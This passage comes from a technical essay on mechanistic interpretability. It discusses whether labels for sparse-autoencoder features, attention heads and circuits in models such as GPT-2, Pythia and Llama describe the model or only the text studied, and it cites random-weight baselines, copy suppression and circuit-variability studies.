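If the choice of text is arbitrary, one option is to train SAEs on text that the model generates from an empty prompt, as *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) did. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features recurred across two seeds, against 13% to 22% with instruction datasets, a kind of text that this model had not been trained to handle. But in all five models compared, training on the Pile gave slightly more stable features than training on the model's own text. If labels have to be relative to a distribution, the model's own text is a reasonable choice, but these results do not show that it is the right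 one.

### Readable features in random networks

The opposite experiment keeps the text and replaces the weights with random numbers. This network has learned nothing, so a method that finds features in it as good as those in the trained network is not measuring what the trained network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of randomised copy, one of which kept the trained vectors for individual tokens. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, the researchers gave the language model passages with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature.

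In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The gap was wider in small models, and earlier work had found that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues took a trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the method needs some consistent structure, and the text and a fixed vector for each token seem to provide enough.

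A short calculation suggests why. Suppose each input vector x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of strengths, nearly all zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same. If an SAE could recover z before the layer, it may also be able to recover it afterwards, in which case its features will be active on the same words. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may even add to it. They did not settle which of these two effects explains the results for Pythia.

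Another measure did separate the networks. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. H is 0 for a feature that is active on a single token and 1 for one split equally between two. In trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features stand for more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Most of their features responded to one token or a handful.

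A label such as "active on the word 'the'" can be correct for a feature of a network with random weights. It is a response label, and it is true because of both the weights and the text. A high score for the label is not evidence that the model learned the feature or uses it for anything. On a historical theory of function, such a feature has no function.

Later results suggest that the choice of measure matters a lot. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies the same search for readable features to individual activation dimensions in three trained models and in randomised copies of them. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68. Of the 175 features tested, none reached the threshold for discovery in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every finding with the same method's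 result on randomised weights, but calls this a low bar.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a different baseline, keeping the trained model and the text but randomising the SAE's dictionary. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. They did about as well as ordinary ones (0.73 against 0.72) on an editing test, in which changing features should make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

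Even with the limit of 0.8, training could change these dictionaries considerably, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is clearly worse than an ordinary SAE but surprisingly good for a random dictionary.

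### Features of the activations and features of the model

In January 2025, two researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a general reason to expect such results. They distinguished features of the activations, which describe the statistical structure of a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. They argued that methods that decompose one layer at a time will probably find features of the activations. For example, the SAE's loss measures how well the SAE rebuilds X and does not depend on what later layers do with X.

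Their simplest example is a network with two inputs, x and y, that treats them as independent, although every point in the data lies on a complicated curve. Suppose, for example, that the network computes x + y, and that y always equals x² in the data. The activations then lie on a parabola, and a researcher who studies them might label a feature "position along the parabola", but the network never uses the relation between x and y. If the data had followed a straight line instead, the same weights would have led to a different label. Real text reflects more regularities of the world than any finite model can use, so a model's activations will contain many that it ignores.

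A second example concerns how to divide up what the model does use. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Give blue, red, square and circle four directions of length 1 at right angles, so that a blue square is the sum of "blue" and "square". A dictionary with four entries can then take either of two forms:

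| Entries | A blue square as a sum | Active entries | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, square, circle | 1 × blue + 1 × square | 2 | 2 |
| Blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | 1.41 × blue square | 1 | 1.41 |

Both descriptions rebuild every activation perfectly. The SAE's penalty favours the second, whether it counts active entries or adds up their strengths, but the model uses the first. The researchers argue that the model need not use the sparsest description, so sparsity can't be used to tell which one it uses. They do not claim that SAEs always find combinations. If several colours and several shapes were active at once, separate entries would be sparser, because three of each would take six separate entries but nine combinations.

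Several readers replied that one can test a feature by intervening on it. They argued that if changing the feature changes the output in the way its label implies, the model must be using that feature. The researchers accepted this as some evidence but doubted that anyone knows exactly what the output should be after an intervention. They also asked how one could use the test to distinguish a true feature from a direction that is merely close to one.

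The parabola, like the two inputs that are always equal, shows that interventions can tell us whether a label describes the model or the data only if they break the data's correlations. Moving the activation from (2, 4) to (3, 9) changes the output from 6 to 12, as the label predicts, so the label passes this test. It fails only if somebody tries a point off the curve, such as (2, 9), where the output is 11 and "position along the parabola" has no value. Someone who thinks a label holds only for given inputs could object that those inputs never produce (2, 9).

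Interventions are still worth doing, because a feature's readability is a poor guide to whether it affects the output. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), features of Gemma 2 that affect the output scored 0.15 points lower than control features on a 1-to-5 scale of how coherent they seemed.

Other readers suggested building downstream effects into the search. A transcoder, for example, learns to predict a layer's output from its input, and other methods train an SAE to preserve the whole model's predictions. The researchers welcomed this but thought the readers had conceded their point, since these methods use information that one layer's activations don't contain. They also doubted that current versions go far enough. One reader pointed out that if a layer only rotates the parabola, a transcoder will find the same irrelevant curve in both the layer's input and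 its output. The researchers preferred to decompose the weights directly, an approach now called parameter decomposition.

In the reply that concedes the most, a reader argued that the true breakdown may not matter. The model does not think in English, the reader said, and our job is to translate. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle", we can add up their effects to get the effect of "red", and we have learned which concepts the model represents. The researchers answered that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly but which nobody can read. The reader accepted the comparison but still saw a large difference between knowing the concepts in an inconvenient form and not knowing them at all.

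That seems right for describing inputs that resemble the data, but it is less convincing for prediction. Suppose the data contain no red circles. A dictionary of combinations then has three entries, none of which helps predict what the model will do with a red circle, while a dictionary of colours and shapes already covers the case. So "red square" may be an acceptable label for monitoring familiar inputs but a poor one for anticipating how the model will handle new ones.

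### Tests for a label about the model

A response label needs to pass only the first test in this table, but a label meant to describe what the model has learned or used should pass the others too.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| It holds on other kinds of text, or names the text it is for | The pattern belongs to one collection |
| The same method does clearly worse on random weights | Any network would pass the pattern on from the input |
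| The same method does clearly worse with a random dictionary | A large set of directions is enough to get the score |
| The predicted effect appears when the feature changes against the data's correlations | The model ignores the relation in the label |
| Later components read this feature, not parts of it separately | The label divides the computation in the wrong place |

The first test gives some support to both sides. A BERT neuron's label changed with the text collection, which supports the view that labels need a stated set of inputs, but a few trends held in all four collections, so there is some hope of doing without one. The results on random networks and the argument from Apollo Research favour looking at weights, because they show how much of a readable label can come from the text alone.

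A label can describe the model and still be conditional. For the AND unit, the label "copies x1 whenever x2 is 1" passes the first test because it includes its condition. It also passes the last test if later components use the unit's output as the value of x1.

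## Does one attention head do different jobs on different text?

BERT's neuron 221 got a different label from each collection of text, but each label was based on ten sentences. Researchers have also studied attention heads by removing them or examining their weight matrices, which makes it easier to tell whether a head does different things on different text or its first label was too narrow.

### One head, two tasks

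Head 10.2 of GPT-2 small (head 2 in layer 10, counting from 0) copies digits from earlier in the text, such as the 8 in a series of captions that runs "Image 2/8", "Image 5/8". It also helps predict the random-looking characters, in an encoding called base64, that follow "pic.twitter.com/" in a web address. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found both behaviours by training SAEs on the combined output of all 12 heads in a layer. Each feature direction d then has 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature:

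share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_0‖ + … + ‖d_11‖)

For each head, the researchers read the ten features with the highest shares. They then checked head 10.2 without SAEs. They wrote artificial prompts for each of the two tasks, ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time, and measured how much the model's loss rose on average. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks, so the head matters for both, at least compared with the other heads in the layer. The ablation doesn't show whether it does two things or one thing that both tasks need. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes separating the functions inside a single head as an open problem.

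From the same reading of features, Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the model's 144 heads do at least two tasks. They counted every head except the 14 whose ten features were all closely related. Of the rest, 8 had one or two exceptions, 4 had features of exactly two kinds, and 118 were more mixed. They call the estimate a lower bound, because a head with ten related features may have a second role that doesn't appear in those ten.

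The estimate could also be too high, because it depends on how broad a label is allowed to be. All ten features of head 5.10 track the subject of the text and promote words that fit it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues accept that one could plausibly call it a general "context" head. The 90% is therefore the share of heads in which one annotator saw no single theme at one level of detail.

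### Heads that are dormant on some text

A head's attention shares have to add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. Many heads instead put most of their attention on the first token of the text. The value vector they copy from that token is very small, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explain sinks with a toy task. Most characters in a sequence depend only on the character before them. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeats the one just before the trigger, so "at" is followed by "a". The researchers trained a transformer with a single head on such sequences. At trigger characters, the head attends to the preceding character and copies it. Everywhere else, it attends to the sink. Removing the head ruins the copying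 but doesn't affect the other predictions.

Llama 2-7B has a similar head, head 25 of layer 16. It attends almost entirely to attention sinks on text from Wikipedia, but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero raised the model's loss considerably on the code and hardly changed it on Wikipedia.

Somebody who studied only Wikipedia would conclude that this head does nothing, as with the AND unit when x2 is always 0. But "active on GitHub" is not a good label either, because the head has no access to the source of a text. Some signal in the residual stream must distinguish code from prose, and a better label would describe that signal. Testing the head on English comments inside programs, or on Wikipedia articles that quote code, could help identify it.

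Heads that are dormant on a whole kind of text may be unusual. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B send their attention while the model processes novels. Sinks, which included newlines and the first 64 tokens, received 60% of all attention. But the median head put at least 90% of its attention on sinks at only 3.8% of tokens, so most heads were at least partly active nearly all the time.

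### Successor heads on ordinary text

Some attention heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) identified them from the weights, using nearly the same token-to-token table that Elhelo and Geva used later. The table differs only in that each token's vector first passes through the model's first block of neurons. A head counts as a successor head if it promotes the next item above every other item in the series for more than half of a list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens. Such heads occur in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

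The researchers then examined what the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B does on 128 random passages from the Pile. They ablated its direct effect on the output at every token and recorded where the loss rose. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. About a third came from three other behaviours: completing acronyms, copying earlier tokens, and promoting an item that comes later in a series but isn't next. The remaining 28.7% fitted none of the four categories.

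The acronym cases look quite different from counting. After "Medical Research Council Technology (", for example, the head helps the model produce "MR". Gould and colleagues consider the head the cleanest example then known of a single language model component with two distinct behaviours.

The test on weights correctly showed that the head increments items in a series, but it covered only those items. The same table also shows the head promoting later items in a series more than earlier ones, which is one of the extra behaviours. Examining the rows for ordinary words such as "Technology" might have revealed the acronym behaviour too, but the researchers had no reason to look there until they had run the model on text.

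### From "negative name mover" to "copy suppression"

The best-studied change of label is for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues called a Negative Name Mover. In their two-name sentences, the head lowers the score of the correct answer, "Mary", and the label did not explain why a model would learn to do this.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, an open dataset of web text like that used to train GPT-2. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers proposed a general rule that the head suppresses a token if earlier components predict it and it is already in the text. Under this rule, the two-name sentences are an ordinary case. The Name Movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence,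 so the head suppresses it.

They first checked the rule on the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these, the suppressed token was among the model's top ten predictions, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

They also checked the rule in the weights. In the table of what the head writes, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. A second table, from the query and key matrices, shows where the head attends when the model is about to predict a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, the strongest match is an earlier occurrence of the same token. Neither figure depends on how often a token appears in text.

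Finally, the researchers measured how much of the head's effect the rule covers. They deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the damage with that of ablating the head's whole direct effect:

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head ablated)

D is the average KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original model's. The share was 76.9% over OpenWebText and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most.

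This score of 76.9% is high for such a short label, but the test kept the head's actual attention to the tokens the rule selects, so the rule never had to predict how strong the suppression would be. The score is therefore not the share of the head's behavior that the label predicts. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much.

### False labels and narrow ones

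The label "Negative Name Mover" is accurate for the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, but it is too narrow to be true of the head in general, because the head suppresses "love" and "Beijing" as readily as "Mary".

Studying more varied text also improved the explanation of the narrow task, because the old label was incomplete even on the original sentences. It gives no reason to expect the head to change if somebody removes the Name Movers. On the new label, the head should then have less to suppress, and it does. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues found that removing all three Name Movers did so little damage. Head 10.7 and another negative head, 11.10, together account for 39% of the compensation among later heads.

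Another team had called the same two heads "factual recall heads", and that label did worse. It came from prompts that state a falsehood and then ask for the fact, for example by saying that Australia's official language is Indonesian. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten raised the number of prompts GPT-2 answered correctly from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. But when the prompt stated the truth instead, the same change made the model repeat it less often, on under 70% of prompts. That drop is expected if the heads suppress copying, but not if they recall facts. The old label seemed to fit only because every prompt in the original experiment stated a falsehood.

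It can be hard to tell which kind of mistake a label contains. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) initially described head 3.0 of GPT-2 small as testing whether a token has occurred before. Its false alarms seemed to increase with the number of different tokens in the text, as they would in a simple memory that fills up. But the texts with more different tokens were also longer. With the length fixed at 200 tokens, the false-alarm rate was 100% even with only five different tokens, so Balogh relabelled head 3.0 as one that attends to everything earlier in the text.

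The control refutes the explanation that the head is a memory that fills up, but the new label may go too far. In Balogh's own sentences, the head gave a repeated word's first occurrence an average attention of 0.277, compared with 0.005 for a random earlier position when the word was new. Kissane and colleagues also identify the head as a duplicate-token head, based on eight of its ten features. Balogh counted a false alarm whenever a new token sent more than a tenth of its attention anywhere in the earlier text. A head that detects repeats and otherwise attends to a sink might therefore fail this test too.

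### Mixtures and specialists

Oskin's survey of Mistral-7B suggests that heads with one clear job are rare. The survey sorted each head's attention, excluding attention sinks, into twelve operations such as "previous token", "17 to 64 tokens back" and "an earlier occurrence of the current token". In the median head, the leading operation accounted for only 23% of this attention. By this measure, one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse.

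As with head 5.10, the result depends on the categories. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure. Most of the operations also describe where a head attends rather than what it does there. For example, a copy-suppression head attends to the predicted token wherever it last occurred, whether 5 tokens back or 500, so the survey would split that one job across several categories.

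*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied heads that find a planted sentence in a long document and copy it. Earlier work had listed the heads that do this most often. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads did it at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 did it at some step. Of the heads that did it at either of two consecutive steps, only 28% did it at both. Removing the heads that were copying at each step did far more damage than removing the same number from the earlier list. This is partly expected, because the researchers chose those heads for having just attended to the right token. But the earlier list clearly misses many heads that sometimes copy the sentence.

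Averages can also hide a head that has opposite effects on different prompts. Campregher and colleagues sorted their prompts by the kind of answer and found that head 5 of layer 24 in Pythia-6.9B supports the false statement when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero (0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78), so a study that looked only at the average would probably miss it. In the smaller GPT-2, the main heads' effects varied in strength with the subject but never reversed. Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads become more specialised as models grow, although two models from different families are weak evidence for a trend.

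A head that favors the true answer on some prompts and the false answer on others might still have only one job. This head's weights mostly encode words connected with English-speaking Commonwealth countries. If it simply promotes those words, it will favor whichever answer is closer to them, and whether that answer is true will depend on the prompt.

Conversely, one head can help on tasks that look unrelated. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads that improve translation across different languages and grammatical problems when researchers force them to attend to a relevant word. The paper suggests that these heads' outputs have a shared component, but doesn't identify it. Until someone does, we can't say whether such a head has one general job or several specific ones.

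### Labels with conditions

Someone who thinks the weights fix the label can accept all these cases by including the conditions in the label, as in "copies x1 whenever x2 is 1" for the AND unit. The label "on code, do X; otherwise do nothing" is true on all inputs, including prose, and the text determines only which part of it applies.

This reply works well for head 5.1 of GPT-2 small, a known induction head. Kissane and colleagues found that it mainly continues a repeated sequence when at least two tokens in a row match. On random repeated tokens, the head's attention to the token that should come next rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches. In real text with longer matches, changing a token so that only one still matched cut this attention from 0.55 to 0.05. Head 5.5, another induction head, still scored 0.43 after the same change. "Continues a repeated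 sequence if at least two tokens match" is hardly longer than the old label, and it applies to any text.

If a label can include any number of conditions, every component has a correct one. For example, a unit with 20 inputs and one output, each 0 or 1, can receive 1,048,576 different input patterns, and a table listing the output for each pattern describes the unit perfectly. If the unit computes AND, the phrase "all inputs are 1" can replace the table. Most functions of 20 inputs have no such summary, because there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 of them, far more than there are short descriptions. The weights determine the table in both cases, but people would only call the short summary a label.

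The conditional labels for real heads fall between these extremes:

| Head | Label with its conditions | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Toy copying head | After "t", "e" or a space, copies the preceding character; otherwise does nothing | Nothing, for that task |
| GPT-2 small, 10.7 | Suppresses a predicted token that is already in the text | How strongly and exactly when; 23% of the effect |
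| Llama 2-7B, layer 16, head 25 | Active on code, dormant on prose | What in the text activates it, and what it then does |
| Pythia-1.4B, successor head | Next items, later items, acronyms and copies | A rule for choosing among them; 28.7% of the benefit |
| GPT-2 small, 10.2 | Copies digits; predicts base64 in web addresses | Any link between the two, and possibly other tasks |

We can test whether a label is a rule or a list by trying it on text that nobody used in writing it. The label "copy suppression" holds up well for head 10.7, which suppresses the expected continuation more than any other head in GPT-2 small even on random tokens repeated in the same order, where there are no names or sentences. We can't predict from the description of head 10.2 what that head will do on a recipe or a poem, so the description may need a new entry for each new kind of text.

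The conditions may also follow a regular pattern that can't be described briefly. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the model's final internal state, which heads were copying at that moment, and its predictions were fairly accurate (F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86 in five models). That state comes after the heads have run, so the small network may have been detecting traces of what they had already done. But a separate analysis found that the state also correlates strongly with which heads will copy one or two tokens later. This suggests that the pattern isn't random, but a network that predicts when heads copy isn't a label, and nobody has yet derived a label from it.

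When a list can't be shortened, the head may be the wrong thing to label. If separate directions inside head 10.2 handle digits and web addresses, as in the decomposition that Gentile and colleagues used for image models, each direction could have its own short label. If the same directions handle both, the head will still need the list.

However, people usually want one name for a head, and the name they choose depends on the text they study. "Successor head" is a reasonable name for the head in Pythia-1.4B because succession is its largest known contribution on the Pile. On a collection of reports full of abbreviations, its largest contribution might be to acronyms. A researcher who started there could have called the same head an acronym head, even though the weights fix both jobs.

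## Do different prompts reveal different mechanisms for one task?

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B does several jobs, but a role label can also fail within a single task. A role label names a step in an algorithm, which researchers usually work out from one kind of prompt. If the model handles other prompts for the same task differently, a label such as "S-Inhibition" may be correct only for sentences like those Wang and colleagues wrote.

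Repeating the search on new prompts may give a different circuit only because the search is unreliable. To show that the mechanism differs, one also has to check whether the two circuits do different things.

### The two-name task on changed prompts

Wang and colleagues' proposed algorithm drops any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this by adding "Mary was happy" to the usual sentence, and in a second version "Mary sat on a bench" as well. They measured the gap between the two names' scores in both the full model and the original circuit, then searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt.

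| Times "Mary" occurs | Gap in full model | Gap in original circuit | Gap in new circuit | Connections in new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | (same circuit) | 110 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 | 120 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 | 130 |

When both names are repeated, the original circuit favors "Mary" more strongly than the model it is supposed to explain, because of the ablation. Only "John" was repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit includes the connections into the Duplicate Token Heads from the second "John", and the ablation replaces the others with averages. Those heads therefore receive the signal that "John" occurs twice but never that "Mary" does, which effectively gives the circuit the right answer.

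The new circuits contain the same 26 heads and all the old connections, plus ten connections for each extra "Mary". So the model uses the same heads for both names. Nainani and colleagues drop the "S" and speak of "Inhibition" heads, because these heads can suppress either name. As with "Negative Name Mover", more varied prompts led to a broader label. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. One Previous Token Head mostly attends to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

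Good average scores can hide prompts on which a circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. The divergence averaged 5.15 for the two-name circuit and reached 14.64. Many of the worst prompts involved giving somebody a kiss or a necklace, so they suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. A circuit for completing a range of years did better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

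The two-name result is probably less damaging than it looks. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain the choice between two names, while this measure covers every possible next token. The replacement prompts could also mention other objects and places, so the ablated components carried information about a different sentence. Something similar clearly happened with the third circuit, which completes documentation for computer code. Seven of its ten worst cases shared one replacement prompt, which skewed the circuit's predictions towards words from that prompt.

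### How much circuits vary between samples

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but most later studies use automated methods. These methods score every connection by activation patching, average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the scores exactly for GPT-2 small. A score's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean, so a connection's importance depends considerably on the prompt, even among prompts that follow the same pattern. The relative variation was larger with a common fast approximation, where the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

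To see what this does to whole circuits, they repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same data and compared the results by their overlap:

overlap(A, B) = (connections in both A and B) / (connections in A or B)

The circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average between resamples and by 0.80 when the prompts were paraphrased. It would be surprising if rewording prompts mattered less than redrawing them. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tasks, because the paraphrasing average leaves out one of the three. The method's settings could matter even more. In a Llama model, changing how the method combined scores and what it used as a replacement produced a circuit that overlapped with the typical one by 0.09.

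However, many of these circuits were poor explanations. On the two-name task, the circuits for that Llama model had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them reveal little about the model's mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from cases where several circuits would remain equally good with any amount of data.

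Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, connects differences between circuits to differences in behaviour. Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Sun scored every connection on each combination, and linked combinations whose rankings of the connections correlated at 0.6 or more. This produced about five families, including one with problems in which the first number is longer and another with problems in which the second is longer. The accuracy of a model that had fully learned addition should not depend on the order of the numbers, but for some pairs of lengths, swapping them changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20%.

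The number of families depends on the threshold, rising from one at 0.4 to 64 as the threshold approaches 1. Sun also accepts that two different circuits may carry out the same algorithm. The scores measure effects on performance, so they could differ simply because the model gets more of one kind of problem wrong. The families are a good reason to suspect separate mechanisms, but running the circuit from one family on the problems of another would be a stronger test.

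### Rare words and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran such a test on a task simple enough that the required rule never changes. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. They varied only how common the words are in the training data, using four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for length. A control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to the words' frequency.

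They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the whole model and removes a connection whenever replacing its contents keeps the circuit's predictions within a set distance of the model's. They ran it on five Pythia models under five conditions, with three independent samples of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

The results initially suggested specialisation. Circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, and circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. In the largest model, only 15% of all connections found appeared in all five conditions.

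To test what the differences do, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions share, added the ones they had classed as specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
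| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The connections found for each word-frequency band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. Connections that served only rare words should help much less with common ones. The small advantage that the connections found had on their own band was no longer significant when the researchers ablated with averages instead of activations from another prompt.

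The connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in models above 70M parameters. Those shared by all five recover only 14% to 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model. A single route through the network should be among the connections shared by all five, so the pattern makes more sense if the model has several interchangeable routes and small differences between samples determine which one the algorithm keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the result "phantom specialization".

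In this study, the role labels of individual heads largely hold across prompts. The heads that carry out the copying, by attending to the previous token or continuing a repeated sequence, are concentrated in the strict core. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer are in this core. The connections specific to one band come disproportionately from attention sinks and from heads that spread their attention widely.

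Some of the evidence is less clear. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. That seems plausible, because in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

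In another test, they replaced the contents of the residual stream at the last word with those from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. But that figure is for the layer where the replacement worked best, which was late in every model, where the stream may already contain the finished answer. So the test shows that the models store the answer in the same way for all bands, but it is weaker evidence about how they arrive at it.

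Word frequency does affect when the model's prediction settles. For rare words, it settles after 78% to 90% of the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The researchers don't know why.

### Two ways to test a circuit

Whether researchers notice that circuits are interchangeable depends on how strictly they test the circuits. Suppose a circuit contains the connection from head A to head B but none of A's other connections. In an edge-level evaluation, only B receives A's real output, and every other component receives what A would have sent on a corrupted prompt. In a source-level evaluation, which most studies use, every later component receives A's real output because A is the source of at least one connection in the circuit.

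The source-level test can be far too lenient. In Pythia 1.4B, the connections shared by all five conditions score 12% at edge level but about 97% at source level. A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that this small core is nearly the whole mechanism, and would have no reason to look for other connections that could complete it.

A method that finds no difference between mechanisms may be unable to detect one. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt indicated which rule to use. One rule required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to give a memorised answer that depended only on the last token. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and removing neuron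 blocks did the reverse, so the two rules depended on different components.

The same methods found two mechanisms in these six models. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing, although two mechanisms that researchers built into a tiny model are probably easier to detect than two that a language model developed on its own.

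The researchers list several other limits. They studied one family of models, two tasks and one way of varying the input. They treated each connection as either in a circuit or out of it at every position in the text, so two bands that used the same connection at different positions would have looked alike. They did not look inside components, where separate directions might handle rare and common words. The transfer test could miss an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points, depending on the model.

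Changing the wording may matter more than changing the frequency of the words. Bayat Makou and colleagues discuss work by Franco and colleagues, who traced the two-name task one prompt at a time and found that the circuits fell into families by sentence template. A Name Mover could keep its role while carrying different internal signals. Its role label would then hold across templates, but a description of how it performs that role would not. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another.

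### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits that perform the same task. They found one circuit for the two-name task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty on every connection in the first. Both circuits scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common, an overlap of 4.1%. The researchers also found a circuit of just three connections and, for each of the three, another good circuit without it. They conclude that a circuit should count as one valid explanation among many.

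Unlike Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues set everything outside a circuit to zero and trained the selection of connections to do the task in that state. A search over some 30,000 connections might assemble a circuit that can do the task alone but contributes little when the whole model runs. The complementary test gives some reason to suspect this. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is set to zero. If the latter is true, the second circuit's success is poor evidence about how the model normally operates.

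A further worry is that a circuit may describe a task no better than it describes any other. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, including addition, the two-name task and science questions. They did this once with attention heads and whole neuron blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons, in five models. They then asked how much of each example's circuit recurs in at least half of the examples, and whether removing a task's own circuit does more damage than removing another task's. These are the results for the better known of the two search methods they used:

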